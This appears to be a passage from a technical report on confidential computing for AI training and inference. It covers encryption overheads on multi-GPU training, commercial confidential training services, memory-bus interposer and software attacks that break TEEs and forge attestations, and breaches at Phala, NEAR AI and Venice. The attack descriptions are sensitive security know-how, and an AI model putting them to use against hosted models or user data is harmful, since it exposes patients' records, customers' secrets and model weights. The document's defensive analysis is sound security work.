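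Training involves more secrets than inference, and they last longer. The dataset may contain medical records or trade secrets. The gradients, which are the corrections calculated for each weight, depend directly on those examples. The training software also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, in case of a crash. Each checkpoint is a usable model, so it has to be encrypted before it leaves the TEE, with a key that will still be available after a restart. The final weights need the same protection as any other secret model, and they may also contain memorized parts of the dataset.

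Large models train on many GPUs, which must keep exchanging results. In the most common arrangement, each GPU has its own copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then add up their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. They usually do this by passing the gradients around a ring. With N GPUs, this takes N − 1 steps to add up the pieces and another N − 1 to distribute the totals, so eight GPUs need fourteen steps. If the links are untrusted, the sender must encrypt and the receiver must decrypt at every step.

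Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that encryption could greatly slow training on several GPUs. On four GPUs, each round of training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Training software normally sends gradients in many small messages so that it can communicate and calculate at the same time. Encryption added overhead to each message, so sending fewer, larger ones reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times.

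Later tests on commercial hardware gave far better results. Verma and Drean compared ordinary and confidential training on machines with eight GPUs, using both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

| Model and hardware | Full fine-tuning: throughput lost | LoRA: throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on H200 GPUs | 18.0% | 32.3% |
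| Llama 3.3 70B on B300 GPUs | 21.0% | 29.7% |

LoRA has a larger loss because it does less computation per step but needs much of the same coordination. Asad and Grunseid measured a smaller loss, 10–13%, when training two models of just over 40 billion parameters on eight B200s. They attribute all of it to encrypted communication among the GPUs. Verma and Drean also blame slower commands from the CPU and encryption of CPU memory.

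According to Verma and Drean, the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, isolates a group of GPUs from the rest of the machine but leaves the NVLink connections among them unencrypted, so someone who could tap those connections could read the gradients. The Blackwell generation encrypts the connections. It also treats the switch that joins the GPUs as untrusted, so the switch can no longer add up gradients in transit and the GPUs must do it themselves.

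All of these tests used a single machine with at most eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. The results are therefore good evidence that confidential fine-tuning is practical, but they provide little evidence about training a frontier model from scratch on thousands of GPUs.

### Training as a commercial service

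Opaque Systems, which grew out of a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, sells a confidential computing platform to businesses. On its Microsoft marketplace page, Opaque offers AI agents, analytics, machine learning and automation, and says that data stays encrypted during analysis and inference. Several organizations can use the platform to analyze their data together.

Many business systems also use retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In conference slides, Opaque (2026) warns that retrieval databases often lack the access rules of the systems the documents came from. It adds that information deleted from the original database can survive in a model's weights and in saved copies. Encrypting the computation would not fix either problem by itself.

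Opaque's claims about training have changed. At a product launch in June 2024, the company said its platform enabled model training on encrypted customer data (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Yet Crowdfund Insider's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B to Expand Confidential AI Platform for Enterprises* lists confidential training among the areas the company planned to expand into with new funding in February 2026. In May 2026, Opaque bought training technology from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, according to SiliconANGLE's *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi’s TII* (2026).

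That technology relies on homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the data. The company says its next version, OPAQUE 3.0, covers training and fine-tuning as well as inference and agents (*OPAQUE and TII Launch Open Standard for Verifiable AI Governance*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). It scheduled the general release for July 2026 (*Abu Dhabi’s TII joins new AI security standard*, Middle East AI News). Homomorphic encryption still takes minutes to process a paragraph with a small model, so customers would want to know which parts of a training run it protects and which rely on TEEs.

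Silo, from Workshop Labs and Tinfoil, has the narrower purpose of letting customers privately fine-tune a large open model on sensitive data and privately use the result. Tinfoil (2026) says Silo runs on Tinfoil Containers, a service for running a customer's own software in TEEs with several GPUs. The customer's software checks the TEE against a public transparency log and does not have to rely on a checking service run by Tinfoil. Anyone can download the original model, so the secrets are the customer's data and the fine-tuned weights.

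Verma and Drean say that Tinfoil worked with Workshop Labs to measure how much confidential computing slowed the fine-tuning of Kimi K2-Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on several Hopper GPUs. Their published training results, shown in the table, are for Gemma and Llama. If Silo's slowdown is similar, a fine-tuning job that normally takes ten hours would take about twelve to fifteen. Tinfoil sells this kind of service and measured only one run in each mode, but its results show a larger slowdown than NVIDIA advertises and identify where the extra time is spent.

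## How the protection has failed

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks to confidential inference into two kinds. Systemic risks come from flaws in components that many operators share, such as a chip, its firmware or a cryptographic algorithm. Introduced risks come from how an operator designs, builds or configures its own service. An operator can reduce introduced risks through security reviews and red-team exercises, in which hired attackers try to break in. For systemic risks, it mostly has to watch for newly published flaws and install the vendor's patches. For models that need SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws.

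### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers published several attacks that no patch can fully fix. A TEE sends ciphertext to memory over connections that someone with access to the server can tap. The researchers tapped them with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

Such a tap is useful because server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. In simplified form, the ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper cannot decrypt it but can spot the repeats, which can be enough to work out a secret key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls deterministic encryption a major root cause of the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and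 colleagues, 2026) says that the server version dropped this feature as part of raising the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

The table compares three attacks from 2025 with DDRop, a successor from September 2026. It draws on SecurityWeek for WireTap, KU Leuven for Battering RAM, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) for the DDRop attack. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

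| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The server's attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Protected data and broken attestation |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
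| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | On TDX, a victim's memory and forged attestations |

WireTap, TEE.fail, Battering RAM and DDRop all require physical access to the server. The first two only read the traffic on the memory bus, while the other two interfere with it. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000, so the main surprise was how cheap it had become. DDRop needs one brief visit to install a board, and an attacker who controls the host can then do the rest through software.

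DDRop makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The old data still decrypts correctly, because these TEEs do not check that memory holds the latest value. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory as plain text and restored the original state to hide the change. Intel offers a stricter memory-integrity mode that would block this attack, but the mode would not stop attackers from forging the measurement of a virtual machine they run themselves.

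The vendors do not plan to fix the 2025 attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope and also mentions WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. The DDRop team disclosed its findings to both companies before publication.

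The vendors are partly right, since installing an interposer is much harder in a guarded data center. But customers often buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the company that runs the data center. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access as threats. Because such cheap attacks succeed, the products in the table also fall short of the Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 aims and of RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5.

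Guards do not help against attacks that use only software. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's SEV-SNP. As the server starts, AMD's security processor sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. The attack diverts that processor's reads and writes, so the startup checks pass even though critical protections were never set up. A malicious hypervisor, which confidential computing is meant to defend against, can then read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine or forge its attestation.

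*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret and its firmware version. Someone with the secret can therefore produce a key that appears to come from fully updated firmware, even if the machine is out of date.

### What a forged attestation gives an attacker

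If an attacker taps the server that the hospital uses and reads one patient's notes, only those notes are exposed. If the attacker instead extracts the server's attestation key, they can run any program on an ordinary computer and sign a report stating that it is the approved program in a genuine TEE. The hospital's software accepts the valid signature and encrypts that patient's notes, and then the next patient's, to the attacker's key. A key management service would likewise release the key to a model's weights, and the model owner could not get the copied weights back.

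The forged report looks genuine, so customers cannot tell which machine's key was stolen and have reason to doubt every machine of that type. To stop the attack, somebody has to identify the stolen key, the manufacturer has to revoke it, and each customer's software has to check the list of revoked keys, which some software does not do. The company sol pbc runs an AI model for users' private journals in TEEs, and *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) reports that the journal software does not yet check AMD's list. The evidence that the software receives also does not show who owns the machine or where it is.

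Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on dstack, the software that NEAR AI and Phala build on. With a key extracted from an Intel processor, they ran a language model application outside any TEE and still passed the attestation checks. They could get past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking it by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. A second vendor's signature therefore adds little unless the customer can confirm that both signatures came from the same machine.

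DDRop's forgery is more limited because it does not yield a key that works elsewhere. It changes the measurement of a virtual machine on the tampered server, which can still pass as an untampered one and collect whatever customers send to it.

Two partial defenses are to check that a machine is in a trusted data center and to accept only processors on a list of known ones. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects were adopting both. These defenses make it much harder for someone with a server at home to join a network under a false identity, but they again require some trust in the data center's operator. That is less of a problem for a blockchain project worried about anonymous participants than for a hospital that does not want to trust its cloud provider.

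### Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

The cases that came to light in November 2026 were mostly introduced risks. The problems were in the software, its configuration, and the handling of keys. Nobody is known to have broken the hardware isolation at Phala, NEAR AI or Venice.

The security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and later detected attempts to use some of them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, according to Miller. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that OpenRouter also made 125 endpoints, the connections through which it offers models, ineligible for zero data retention.

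Phala runs only inference in TEEs, but the breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller cites Phala's incident report for a second failure, a break-in through the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. He concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had warned in 2025 that an attacker can observe a TEE running in debug mode, and that if the TEE can decrypt a model in that mode, someone can probably decrypt the model outside the TEE too.

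Providers like Phala carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, yet one of the three cases involved such a provider. Three cases are too few to suggest that these providers are less safe than others. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, but sent it none after November 11.

Phala had already had a different failure in June. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) says a flaw in its cloud service let an attacker change some customers' confidential virtual machines. The attacker added a script that may have read decrypted settings, where customers can store passwords and keys. Phala undid the changes, banned the accounts involved and notified the affected customers, according to its *Post-Mortem* (2026).

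An attacker broke into NEAR AI's system through a flaw in SGLang, the program that ran the model inside the TEE. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker could have observed requests, including confidential ones, on one server on November 8. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE, including their chat histories. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed the stored conversations or uploaded files of its Private Chat service.

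NEAR AI's report attributes the breach to SGLang, but Miller also finds two faults in the company's own setup. It had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, and a bug let a request through the proxy that was supposed to block outside access to them. If he is right, updating SGLang would fix the immediate flaw but leave those functions poorly protected against future flaws. Miller dates the activity to November 6–8.

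NEAR AI says it installed the fix on all its servers. Replacing flawed software in a TEE can take longer when the customer's software accepts only a fixed list of measurements. jer and extro describe how sol pbc introduced a new version to fix two security flaws but kept the old one running while customers updated, and even an updated customer could be connected to it. The fixed list prevents the company from secretly changing its software, but it also delays repairs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw if the key management service still accepts it.

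Venice resells private inference and promises end-to-end encryption. The user's software encrypts the prompt to the TEE and sends a second key, which the TEE uses to encrypt the answer. The researcher KTibow reported that this key is sent outside the encryption. An employee at Venice, or someone who broke into its servers, could replace the key with their own and read the answers. KTibow also warned that the weakness could expose earlier parts of the conversation.

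Miller points to Venice's documentation, which shows that on every request its server rewrites the part of the message containing the key. Attestation protects the TEE's public key from being swapped, but Venice's system had no equivalent protection for the user's key. KTibow found the weakness but did not report that anyone had exploited it.

### What reviewers found and missed

Volunteers had examined all three services before November, because the providers publish much of their code along with their attestations. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software image that NEAR AI had released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. teemoon later wrote that its audits had missed both steps of the attack, which used a flaw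 in the proxy and an administrative function that could run an attacker's code.

The open-source developer Steve Phillips had also reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software in a development mode. Months before the breach, Phala's models had failed a test for backdoors and debugging paths on *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard that rates such services.

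The same dashboard rated NEAR AI higher, largely because anyone could see on a blockchain when the company changed its software. This record helps people detect a secret change, but it does little to show whether the published software has a flaw. In Venice's case, four volunteer reviews since March had covered the relevant code without finding the weakness. Miller did one of them, and Juraj Bednar did two.

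A review that finds no flaws is therefore much weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw. Four clean reviews justify less confidence if the reviewers all make the same assumptions about where to look. Someone also has to act on the reports. NEAR AI could have set a password in August without knowing how an attacker would use the open functions.

More professional review might help. Miller says that professionals have audited only one part of this software, dstack, which zkSecurity examined in 2025. He knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers it. Moore's test followed secrets through a live service, so it caught what code reviews may miss, but it can detect a thief only if the thief tries to use the secrets. The volunteers could at least examine the software. If an ordinary provider with closed software had left out a password, outsiders could not have noticed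 beforehand.

After its breach, NEAR AI said it would examine the inference software and the surrounding services as rigorously as the TEE itself. Apple had already taken this approach for Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud by counting the whole software stack as part of the trusted computing base. Engineers usually try to keep that base small so there is less to check.

Apple's rules for that software would address much of what went wrong in November. A server in a developer mode like Phala's would violate Apple's ban on privileged access. Apple also regularly replaces the inference software shared by different requests, so an intruder who exploited a flaw like NEAR AI's would have less time to watch other users' requests. Apple's devices check directly whether to trust the server software, while Venice's customers relied on an intermediary that could change their keys. Apple uses its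 hardware ledger and second root of trust to guard against stolen attestation keys.

Apple can do this partly because it makes the phones and controls the server software, while a request through OpenRouter or Venice crosses several companies' systems. Apple's approach also gives reviewers far more code to read, and a flaw in any of it could matter.
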